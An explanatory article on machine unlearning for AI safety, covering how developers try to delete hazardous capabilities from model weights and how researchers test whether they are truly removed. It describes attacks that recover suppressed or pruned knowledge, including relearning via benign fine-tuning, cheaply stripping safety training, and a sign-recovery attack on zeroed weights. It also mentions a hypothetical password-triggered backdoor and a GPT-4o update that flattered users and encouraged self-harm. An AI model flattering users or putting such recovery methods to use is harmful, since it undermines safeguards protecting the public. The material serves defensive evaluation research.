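# Deleting capabilities from trained AI models so that they cannot be recovered

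## What it means to delete a capability from a trained model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. During training, a program shows the network examples, measures how wrong its output is, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. All of the trained model's knowledge and abilities, from French grammar to answering expert questions in virology, come from the final values of its weights. Deleting a capability means changing those values so that the model loses that capability and keeps the others.

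Such changes are usually called unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in unlearning to about 2016, when engineers and policymakers took it up as a way to honour the European right to be forgotten. A person could ask a company to erase their data after the company had already trained a model on it. Copyright holders later had similar complaints. Unlearning is harder when the aim is safety. The worry then is that a model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and a person who wants that capability back may have the model's weights to work on.

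### Why one weight serves many purposes

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers x from the layer before it and computes h = f(Wx + b). Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases, and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of W belongs to one neuron, and the neuron's entry in h is its activation, which measures how strongly it responds to the current input.

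Language models first go through pretraining, which runs on an enormous body of text and accounts for most of the cost. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a much smaller set of examples. Each step uses the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight rose slightly:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the error

where η sets the size of the step. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can do this, towards any end they like.

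Individual neurons rarely handle a single subject, so a model is unlikely to have a set of virology neurons that could simply be switched off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Part of the reason, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, is that a model that tracks more features (recognisable properties of the input) than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. It can still store the features as overlapping directions in the space of activations, and the overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. This is called superposition, and Elhage and colleagues analysed it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Using a bigger network would not necessarily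 give each neuron a single role, because neurons with several roles also occur in models with spare capacity, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a network small enough to trace by hand. It compresses 16 input features into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. In some versions they placed two features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions along one axis, so erasing B's direction also erased A's. Across 30 such networks, the chance that the B output was higher for an input with B than for one without it fell from 0.853 to 0.499, about the level of random guessing. The error on A more than doubled, from 0.0203 to 0.0457. No linear edit can separate exactly opposite features. If the features lie close to one line but not exactly on it, an edit that removes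 B and spares A must amplify some signal by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. At ρ = 0.99 that is a factor of about seven.

### Zeroing, excision and further training

The most direct edit is zeroing, also called pruning or ablation. Suppose a layer has three inputs, three neurons and no biases, and its second neuron carries the capability.

```
     original            after zeroing        after excision

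  0.8  -0.3   0.5      0.8  -0.3   0.5      0.8  -0.3   0.5
  0.2   0.9  -0.4      0     0     0       -0.6   0.1   0.7
 -0.6   0.1   0.7     -0.6   0.1   0.7
```

Given the input (1, 1, 0), the original layer produces (0.5, 1.1, 0) after f changes the negative value to zero. The zeroed layer produces (0.5, 0, 0). Excision removes the neuron, so the table shrinks to two rows, the layer produces (0.5, 0), and the next layer must lose the column of weights that multiplied the removed neuron's output. The two edited networks produce the same final output for every input.

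Zeroing keeps the network's shape, so fine-tuning can refill the empty row, and the next layer still has the weights that used its output. The zeros also show anyone who opens the file where the capability was, because ordinary training almost never leaves a whole row at exactly zero. Excision leaves no row to refill, although a layer narrower than its neighbours is also a clue. Neither edit changes the other neurons, so if the capability also depended on them, the remaining weights may hold enough for the model to regain it with a little retraining.

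Unlearning by further training keeps every weight in place and changes many of them slightly. It needs two sets of examples: forget data, which show what the model should lose, and retain data, which show what it should keep. The simplest version runs learning backwards on the forget data:

new weights = old weights − η₁ × gradient on retain data + η₂ × gradient on forget data

Unlearning makes new changes to a model rather than reversing its original training. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), these changes leave the model's underlying representations largely intact.

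Unlearning methods are usually compared with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced. RMU works on the model's activations instead of its answers. On forget data, it trains the model to bring the activations h at one chosen layer close to c·u, where u is a fixed random direction and c is a constant, so that later layers cannot use them. On retain data, it penalises drift from the original activations h₀. The loss is the average of ‖h − c·u‖² over forget data plus α times the average of ‖h − h₀‖² over retain data, where α sets the balance between forgetting and retaining.

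RMU was still a standard baseline in 2026, for instance for Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*.

### A test of hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues also supplied the test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, and a model that guesses scores 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, because a list of real weapons questions would help an attacker. To check that these questions work as a stand-in, Li and colleagues also tested a model on 122 biosecurity questions that they thought too sensitive to publish. Its score on the private questions was about the same as its score on the public ones before unlearning, and the two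 scores were also similar after unlearning.

RMU lowered the accuracy of three open models to nearly that of guessing, but barely changed their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The figures are percentages before and after the edit.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
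| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Although the MMLU average held steady, scores on its virology and computer-security questions fell sharply, so the edit also removed legitimate neighbouring knowledge. It is less clear how thoroughly the edit removed knowledge. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict answers from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. But they also concede that RMU, which changes just three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and they exclude relearning in open models from their threat model.

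### Suppression, removal and the reference model

A score near 25% can mean either that the capability has been suppressed or that it has been removed. If it has been suppressed, it no longer shows in the model's behaviour, but the weights still carry it. If it has been removed, the weights make it no easier to regain than the weights of a model that never had it.

Suppression can be very shallow. When Samanta and colleagues left the four hidden numbers unchanged and trained only the output stage to stop reporting B, detection of B fell to 0.504, about as low as erasure had brought it, and the error on A did not change. Restoring a single number, B's output bias, to its old value raised detection to 0.820, because the signal had remained below the level at which the output switches on. When they trained the earlier stage too, the B output looked the same, but restoring its bias did not bring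 detection back (0.501). A linear probe found almost no trace of B, though more flexible predictors still detected some.

Full-size models show a similar gap. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) used RMU to try to remove geography facts from models of 4 and 8 billion weights. After the deepest edits, the models ranked the correct completion first only 47 to 60% of the time. But when Proud and Fram asked about each candidate answer as a yes-or-no question, the models favoured the true answer for every fact in the test, even though the edits had already damaged other abilities beyond the permitted limit. Most of the 12 unlearning methods in *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) left the features of the supposedly forgotten class in the middle layers of image classifiers. Shankar and colleagues found no method in their survey that achieves true forgetting.

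Researchers usually define true forgetting by comparison with a reference model, which a developer trains from scratch without the forget data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for edits that aim to match this model. Because training involves chance, they compare distributions, and require the edited model's to be within a stated tolerance τ of the reference model's on a stated measure of distance. A lower score on questions about the forget data is therefore not always better, since the reference model may get some of them partly right and an edited model that refuses them all has moved away from it. WMDP involves no such comparison, so Yoon and colleagues class it as a measure of suppression.

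For a large model, the reference model usually costs too much to train. It may also have the capability anyway, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could drop every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws something like him. Knowledge of how to synthesize a toxic molecule is likewise a pattern across many documents, and nobody can list them all. If the forget data are incomplete, an edited model could match its reference perfectly and still be dangerous.

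Whether a capability has been removed can depend on how removal is defined. A reader of the essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* imagined a magical scalpel that cuts out everything about Harry Potter but leaves a hole of the same shape, so that a small amount of fine-tuning makes it all fall back into place. One could argue that the scalpel had removed the knowledge. Someone replied in the same thread that if fine-tuning can easily restore the knowledge, there is little reason to be confident that a misuser couldn't do the same. That seems right, so removal has to be judged by how much the weights would help someone trying to regain the capability, and the scalpel fails that test.

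### Who might try to bring it back

A user who can only send prompts sees only the model's outputs. Suppression may be enough against casual attempts, but a determined attacker can run an automated search for prompts that get around it. The provider can also filter prompts and outputs, monitor for abuse and close accounts.

A customer with fine-tuning access can change a model's weights without seeing them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which researchers used this kind of access to remove a closed model's safety training. Li and colleagues note that the provider can still apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, immediately before the model goes into service.

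Once a person has downloaded a model's weights, no defender can counter what they do next, and the developer cannot take the model back. That person can inspect every weight, fine-tune with any data at any learning rate, switch off any filters that came with the model, and start again from a fresh copy when an attempt fails. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose published weights were downloaded over 3 million times a month. Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) warn in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single successful attacker can pass the altered model to everyone else. They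 add that fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits this to well-resourced attackers.

This is why deletion matters most for open-weight models, whose developers offer the weights for download. A company that hosts its own model can accept suppression because it has other defences, but one that publishes the weights can rely only on what it did to them beforehand. Training the model to refuse offers little protection. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Advanced open models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Proud and Fram think open models are not yet advanced enough to make removal from the weights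 critical, and that developers should test the methods before they are.

No edit can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch. Proud and Fram therefore set a target that assumes an attacker with limited resources. Under every attack within those limits, and however the question is posed, performance on the unwanted capability must stay below one threshold and damage to other abilities below another. None of the methods they tried, on models of up to 8 billion weights, met all their requirements.

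Comparing the edited model with a reference model that never learned the capability gives a standard that does not depend on a chosen threshold. If the reference model needs a thousand examples to learn virology and the edited model needs only fifty, the edit has left whoever holds the weights with a head start of 950 examples. The question is whether any edit can reduce that head start to zero.

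## How to tell removal from suppression

A relearning test measures a head start by fine-tuning the edited model and seeing how soon the capability returns. The simplest version trains on the forget data and counts the steps or examples needed to reach a chosen score. Deeb and Roger pointed out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) that this count alone cannot show whether the knowledge was hidden or removed, because it has no baseline. An evaluator can either run the same fine-tuning on a reference model for comparison or choose training data that could not have taught the model what it regains.

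### Comparing with a reference model

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) worked with image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, then used a range of unlearning methods to try to make it forget 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes. They chose atypical pictures because a network can recognise ordinary aeroplanes without having trained on those particular pictures, so a relearning test on ordinary ones would have nothing to measure.

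The reference model, which had never trained on the 500 pictures, labelled slightly under half of them correctly, and several edited models scored about the same. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on retain data alone. The reference model stayed near 50%, while several edited models rose to nearly 100%. The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten pictures, so the correct labels must have come from the edited weights. The models that recovered most tended to be those whose weights had changed least during unlearning.

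Without the reference model, such figures can mislead, because a network can learn a capability quickly even if it never had it. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), one relearning method raised accuracy on a class from 0 to about 66% in a CIFAR-10 classifier that had been retrained without that class. If an edited model also reached 66% with this method, the result would not be evidence that it had stored knowledge of the class.

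Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, turn the comparison into a formula. They study knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as a person and a birthplace. A model retrained without some of the facts partly recovers them by inference from the others, so they count only the excess:

excess recovery = (edited model's score after − before) − (reference model's score after − before)

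The score reflects how highly a model ranks the deleted facts, and "after" means after further training on other true facts. Immediately after unlearning with GraphDPO, a recent method, the edited model ranked the deleted facts nearly as low as the reference model did. Further training then raised the edited model's score more than the reference model's, and the difference was about as large as the drop GraphDPO had produced.

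The excess can also be negative. *UNO* (2025) reports relearning tests on image generators that had unlearned a class. Every edited generator regained less than the reference model on handwritten digits and more on faces. Removing all knowledge of a class could only bring a generator level with the reference model, so something else must have slowed relearning in the digit generators.

### Recovery from unrelated data

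Language models can also regain unlearned knowledge when they are fine-tuned on data that does not contain it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning an RMU-edited model on ten examples of retain data raised its WMDP biosecurity score from 29.9% to 61.6%. The model had scored 64.4% before unlearning.

Training on harmless text can restore forgotten material even when the text is about something unrelated. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as passages about the character. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) had found that text closer in topic to the forgotten material restored more of it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that the closer texts had also come in larger sets, which gave the model more training steps. When they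 equalised the steps and recorded the best score during training, most of the advantage disappeared.

They then tested sentence form directly, on a model that had learned about 200 fictitious authors and unlearned ten of them. To see whether the ten authors' full names would return, they fine-tuned the model either on other facts about those authors, such as their birthplaces, or on questions that asked for different authors' full names in the same wording. The similarly worded questions consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent (training run in reverse on the forget data), they restored names within a few updates, while the other facts restored none. According to Fazel and colleagues, a model retrained without the ten authors regains none of their names under harmless fine-tuning, so the names had remained in the unlearned model's weights.

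But fine-tuning on data that looks unrelated can still help a model answer correctly. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned the same fictitious biographies into multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before the biographies were written, on questions about some of the fictitious authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, evidently because the questions shared patterns that made the right option easier to pick. This does not undermine the result on names, because a full name is much harder to guess than one option in four. But an evaluator should first test the fine-tuning data on a model that never had the knowledge.

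### The held-out-facts test

Deeb and Roger designed their test so that the training data could not give the answers away. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose it had been founded in 1949. If a developer trained a model in each of these worlds and then successfully deleted the date, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the true answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning method, and I mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another.

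Nobody can compute this for a large model, so the test estimates it:

1. Collect facts that cannot be worked out from one another, and split them at random into two groups, T and V.
2. Unlearn both groups.
3. Fine-tune the edited model on T.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

Knowing when the World Health Organization was founded does not help anyone date an unrelated event, so training a model on the dates in T cannot teach it the dates in V, no matter how long the training lasts. But the training can undo whatever blocks the answers. The edit was applied to both groups, so if it only stops the model from producing dates, training on T should also bring back the dates in V. If accuracy on V stays near the level of guessing, the knowledge has probably gone. In an ordinary relearning test, the training data may include the answers being measured, so a rising score could come from either that data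 or knowledge the model still had.

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B, using 628 questions for T and 157 for V. The questions covered the years of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Their recovery rate is the edited model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method they tried, including RMU, among edits that lowered accuracy on retain data by no more than 5%. The rate slightly overstates recovery because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scores 60%, a model with nothing left would still have a rate of about 42%, which is far below 88%.

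To check that T does not teach V, they also invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, a little above guessing. When they taught the model the birth years by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Knowledge added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then delete them will make unlearning look more effective than it is.

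Deeb and Roger checked whether the test also detects hiding that is subtler than blocking all birthdays at once. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half, so the knowledge had to remain intact. They also made the unlearning preserve the model's knowledge of other people's birthdays. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T quickly brought it back to 83%.

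Xiao and colleagues ran the same test in 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B, with some filtering of the questions. The table compares RMU with their most resistant method, which targets less prominent directions in the model's activations. The figures are percentages of correct answers on V, with the score after unlearning to the left of each arrow and the score after retraining on T to the right.

| Questions | Original model | RMU | Most resistant method |
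|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| WMDP biosecurity | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| Years of events | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

RMU does about as badly as it did in 2024. After retraining, a model treated with the newer method scores only a few points above guessing, so the method comes close to removal on this test. It lowers the model's MMLU score by less than two points.

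### Reading the knowledge off the weights

All of these tests infer what the weights hold from how a model behaves after training. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks so simple that they could look at the stored knowledge directly. Each network has two layers and learns a logical formula such as

(x₆ and x₁₅ and x₁₁ and x₁₀) or (x₉ and x₃ and x₀ and x₇) or …

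Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true when every variable in at least one clause is true. In a trained network, some first-layer neurons have large positive weights from the variables of a particular clause and respond when that clause is satisfied. Other neurons counteract false positives. Each clause represents a piece of knowledge, and anyone can read it from the first-layer weights.

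Kodama and colleagues erased clauses using gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. For task vectors, they fine-tuned a copy of the network to be better at recognising the clause, then moved the original weights by the same amount in the opposite direction. For distillation, they trained a network from random weights to copy the old network's outputs on data without the clause. They tuned each method so that the network never recognised the erased clause but still recognised the others as well as possible.

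They compared the clause's weights before and after erasure by cosine distance, which is 0 when the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. Then they fine-tuned each network for up to 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and counted the clause as recovered once the network recognised 80% of the inputs that satisfied it. For formulas whose clauses share no variables, the table gives the share of runs that recovered the clause and the median number of epochs those runs took. It lists separate distances for the neurons that detect clauses and those that suppress false alarms.

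| Erasure method | Cosine distance | Training on the erased clause | Training on all clauses | Training on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 and 0.002 | 100%, 7 epochs | 100%, 9 epochs | 46%, 37 epochs |
| Task vector | 0.004 and 0.017 | 100%, 10 epochs | 100%, 10 epochs | 83%, 14 epochs |
| Distillation | 1.013 and 0.989 | 100%, 17 epochs | 0% | 0% |

After gradient ascent or the task-vector method, the network no longer recognised the clause, but its weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before. Training it on other clauses, with no examples of the erased one, often restored recognition. When clauses shared variables, this happened in 83% of runs after gradient ascent and in every run after the task-vector method. The distilled networks never recovered this way when the clauses had separate variables, but 6% did when variables were shared,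 after about 59 epochs.

A distance near 1 does not by itself prove that the clause is gone, because two networks that start from different random weights can store the same clause in different neurons, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison would find no resemblance. The stronger evidence is that the distilled network never trained on the clause and did not regain it from the other clauses. More surprisingly, it also failed to learn the clause within 60 epochs from data that included all the clauses. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new arrangement of weights cannot easily accommodate another clause.

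They then asked why fine-tuning on other clauses restores the erased one. The erasure might be so shallow that almost any small disturbance undoes it, or fine-tuning might push the weights back toward their original values. To find out, they examined the weights that connect one clause's variables to one neuron. Let d₀ be the change that would restore these weights to their original values, and d_f the change that fine-tuning made. The parallel fraction is the length of the part of d_f that lies along d₀, divided by the length of d_f.

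Suppose restoring a four-variable clause requires a weight change of d₀ = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2). If fine-tuning changes the weights by (0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1), they have moved halfway back along that line, and the fraction is 1. A change of (0.1, −0.2, 0.1, −0.2) is perpendicular to d₀, so the fraction is 0. Changes in random directions would average about 0.42 for four-variable clauses and 0.29 for eight-variable clauses. After training on unrelated clauses, the erased clauses averaged between 0.98 and 1.00 for both gradient ascent and the task-vector method, which means that recovery retraced the path of erasure.

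The measure has a weakness. Because the variables in a clause have interchangeable roles, any training that strengthens the clause will probably raise all its weights by similar amounts, and that alone would make the fraction high. Clauses that nobody had erased also scored well above a random change, though not always as high as the erased ones. When Kodama and colleagues retrained on the original data after gradient ascent, the clauses that had not been erased averaged about 0.74, compared with 0.90 to 0.98 for those that had.

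Larger models show a similar reversal. In Llama-3.1-8B, Xiao and colleagues found that relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change that unlearning had made along the most prominent directions in the activations. Fazel and colleagues explain the reversal in knowledge graphs. An unlearning method deletes a fact by moving the numbers that represent its two entities, which also makes the model less accurate on true facts about those entities. Further training corrects this by moving the numbers back, which also restores the deleted fact.

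### Whether slow relearning proves removal

When knowledge comes back faster than the reference model could learn it, or from data that could not have taught it, the weights must have held some of it. A developer who wants to publish a model's weights needs to argue in the other direction:

1. A model that holds nothing of the capability relearns it as slowly as the reference model.
2. This edited model relearns it as slowly as the reference model.
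3. Therefore, this edited model holds nothing of the capability.

This argument is invalid, just as it would be invalid to conclude that a phone has no battery because it isn't ringing. To reach the conclusion, the developer would have to replace the first premise with the claim that any model which still holds some of the capability relearns it faster than the reference model. There are several reasons to doubt that claim.

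General damage to a model also slows learning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) ran one relearning attack on copies of Llama-3.1-8B edited by 11 methods to forget WMDP material. Three of the edits wrecked the model, making its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) hundreds or thousands of times higher. These models regained at most 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. The five models that had forgotten something and still handled ordinary text regained between 5.9 and 30.2 points. If the methods were judged only by how little accuracy came back, the wrecked models would look like the best deletions. The other three edits barely changed the model, which regained almost nothing because it had so little lost accuracy to recover.

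Damage might also explain why the digit generators in *UNO* relearned more slowly than their reference model. An evaluator can check for damage by teaching both models something new and unrelated to the deleted capability. If the edited model is slow to learn that too, its slowness at virology is not evidence that the virology knowledge is gone. This check would miss damage limited to topics close to the deleted subject, so the new material should include permitted topics close to it.

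Showing that a capability has been removed means ruling out every way of recovering it, but any experiment tries only a few. Deeb and Roger write the quantity of interest as a maximum over attacks, so each attack gives only a lower limit on what the best attacker could regain. When they tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, a wider search over learning rates and training lengths restored accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned original. The results of a relearning test can also depend on the measure. In *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), refitting the last layer of a digit classifier brought back 95% accuracy on the forgotten class in a retrained network and 97 to 99% in four edited ones. The gap was larger when a single linear map was used to translate each network's internal features into those of the original network, which gave 59% for the retrained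 network and 84 to 97% for the edited ones.

The problem is worse when developers train models to relearn slowly, as in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026). A method can then do well on the test by blocking the kind of fine-tuning that the test uses. A comment under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes an extreme case, in which a model answers dangerous questions only if the prompt contains a secret password and its weights resist fine-tuning. The held-out-facts test would not detect the knowledge still in the model. Deeb and Roger concede that their test could also fail if an edit hid each fact in a different part of the network, since unblocking one would not unblock the others. The low scores of Xiao and colleagues' best method are therefore good evidence of resistance to retraining but weaker evidence of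 removal. The researchers leave prompting attacks on it to later work.

Relearning tests can also mislead because they often track loss, the model's average error in predicting each word of a text. In a laboratory protocol of 1,000 words, two words might specify the critical step. If the probability a model gives each of those words falls from 61% to 0.25%, its average loss on the protocol rises by only 0.011. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss on virology papers even though only one of them could guide someone through the procedure.

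Multiple-choice scores can also mislead. A high score after relearning can overstate how useful the model has become, and a low score can miss a skill that the questions don't test. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models and scored the same WMDP questions in two ways. When they took the answer letter the model rated most probable, accuracy returned to about its original level. When they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, accuracy often did not return to that level, especially for models edited by negative preference optimization, which trains a model to give the forgotten answers lower probability. Łucki and colleagues also recovered high scores from RMU models, but those models did not necessarily regain the ability to hold a conversation.

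The held-out-facts test does not work for skills such as programming. It needs pieces of knowledge that are independent of one another, as dates are, whereas practising some parts of a skill improves the rest. The essay on removing information suggests deleting the facts that a skill depends on, such as the syntax of Python. A reader replied that networks may store memorised facts and skills in different kinds of circuit, in which case success in deleting one would not reliably predict success in deleting the other. To test whether a skill has been removed, the evaluator therefore has to use the task itself and compare how much training the edited model and the reference model each need to perform it.

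## What zeroed weights leave behind

Unlearning by zeroing takes little compute, because a developer only has to find the right weights and can skip the training that RMU and gradient ascent need. In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) used it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt remains. They wanted the generator to lose one concept, such as nudity, churches or the style of Van Gogh, and still draw everything else.

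### How ConceptPrune chooses weights

The generator contains 16 feed-forward layers. In each one, a first table of weights produces the activations h, and a second table, W, turns them into the layer's output. ConceptPrune zeroes weights only in W. To find them, Chavhan and colleagues run the model on two sets of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat". They then score every weight:

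score of Wᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖hⱼ‖

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight that carries activation j to output i, and ‖hⱼ‖ is the size of that activation over a set of prompts (the square root of the sum of its squares). A weight becomes zero if its score on the Van Gogh prompts is in the top k% for output i, where k is a setting, and is higher than its score on the plain prompts.

Suppose three weights feed one output, with values 0.5, −0.2 and 0.8. On the Van Gogh prompts, their activations have sizes 2, 10 and 1, so the scores are 1.0, 2.0 and 0.8. On the plain prompts, the sizes are 2, 1 and 1.5, and the scores are 1.0, 0.2 and 1.2. If the cut-off is the top third, only the second weight becomes zero. It is the smallest of the three, but it multiplies an activation that Van Gogh's style makes much stronger.

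Chavhan and colleagues repeat this for the first steps of noise removal, usually ten out of 50, and zero every weight that qualifies in at least one of those steps. The zeroed weights make up less than 3% of the weights in the tables they edit and about 0.12% of the whole model.

The pruned models also resisted attacks that had defeated earlier methods. An automated search for prompts brought back Van Gogh's style in 2% of attempts, compared with 32 to 94% for four other unlearning methods. It brought back parachutes in 34% of attempts, compared with 43 to 100% for three other methods. Nudity was harder to suppress, and the same search succeeded in 64.8% of attempts. Erasing the English springer spaniel also unintentionally erased a few related breeds.

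Chavhan and colleagues described the removal as permanent, and suggested that developers could distribute pruned models without worrying that someone would remove the safeguard. But they tested only attacks that changed the prompt, not the weights. A later paper, *Forget-It-All* (2026), prunes several concepts at once and also found that the second table was the best place to cut.

### Filling in the gaps

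Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Roots Beneath the Cut*, attacked models that they had pruned with ConceptPrune. The zeros in a pruned model are a map of where the concept was. The attacker still needs to know what the missing numbers were, and the surviving numbers offer clues, because the rows and columns of a trained table are correlated. In the simplest case, every row is a multiple of the same pattern:

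```
  0.4   -0.2    0.6
  0.2     ?     0.3
 -0.4    0.2   -0.6
```

The second row is half the first, so the missing weight must be −0.1. A real table mixes many patterns, so the estimates are much rougher. Still, many of a network's weights can be redundant. In *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning* (2013), Denil, Shakibi and colleagues learned only some of each network's weights and predicted the rest from those. In the best case, they predicted more than 95% of the weights with no loss of accuracy.

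Rough estimates of the lost weights are good enough because an attacker mainly needs their signs. Zhang and colleagues checked this using the weights of the original, unpruned model. Restoring the true signs with random sizes brought back much of the generator's ability to draw the erased objects. When they instead restored the true sizes with random signs, it drew those objects even less recognisably than the pruned model did.

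Wrong signs do more harm than wrong sizes because they make contributions cancel. Suppose the lost weights were 0.6, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.5, and the concept produces activations of 1, −1, 1 and −1. The weights added 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.6 to the output. An attacker who gets every sign right but gives every weight a size of 0.4 also adds 1.6. If the attacker gets every size right but the first two signs wrong, the total is −0.6 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.

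*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) gives separate evidence that signs matter. An untrained network identifies about 10% of handwritten digits correctly. Zeroing a well-chosen set of its weights, without training the others, raised this to nearly 40%. Choosing the zeros better and replacing each surviving weight with a constant of the same sign raised it to as much as 86%. The researchers used trained weights to choose the zeros, so the pattern of zeros carried information about the task.

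Zhang and colleagues then ran the attack without using anything from the original model. The recovery required no images or training and took about seven minutes. They tested 12 object classes, generated 500 pictures for each, and counted how many a separate image classifier recognised. The table gives the results for five of the classes and the averages, as percentages.

| Class | Before pruning | After pruning | After recovery |
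|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 94 | 6 | 71 |
| Church | 86 | 8 | 63 |
| School bus | 99 | 2 | 60 |
| Gas pump | 83 | 7 | 31 |
| French horn | 99 | 2 | 26 |
| Average of the 12 erased classes | 93 | 8 | 54 |
| Average of classes meant to survive | 93 | 80 | 91 |

The attack recovered over 70% of the signs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Among the fifth of the weights with the largest estimated values, which matter most, it got 96% of the signs right, compared with 67% among the rest. The sizes of the weights also mattered. With the same signs but smaller sizes, average accuracy on the erased classes rose to only 16%.

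The last row of the table shows that pruning damaged the model's drawings of other objects, and that the attack repaired most of that damage though it was not designed to. This suggests that the filled-in weights function roughly as the originals did.

Other concepts came back less fully. Zhang and colleagues ran a nudity detector on pictures generated from 4,703 prompts. It flagged 461 pictures from the original model, 74 from the pruned model, and 120 after the most successful of three versions of the attack. On 1,000 prompts written to get around safety filters, the corresponding figures were 785, 57 and 173. Artistic styles recovered better than nudity. A standard score for how well a picture matches its prompt, averaged over five painters, was 0.31 for the original model, 0.25 after pruning and 0.30 after the attack.

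The attack requires full access to the weights, so it mainly threatens open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues erased only one concept at a time. Erasing several would leave more gaps and fewer surviving weights to estimate them from, but they did not test whether this makes recovery harder.

They also assumed that the attacker knows which concept is missing. The estimates come only from numbers in the tables, but the results depend heavily on how many estimates the attacker keeps. For churches, accuracy was 12% with one choice and 62% with another. Someone who didn't know to look for churches would struggle to tell which choice had worked. That difficulty is unlikely to protect a model that has lost a dangerous capability, because its developer would probably announce what they had removed.

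### The mark of the edit and the knowledge left behind

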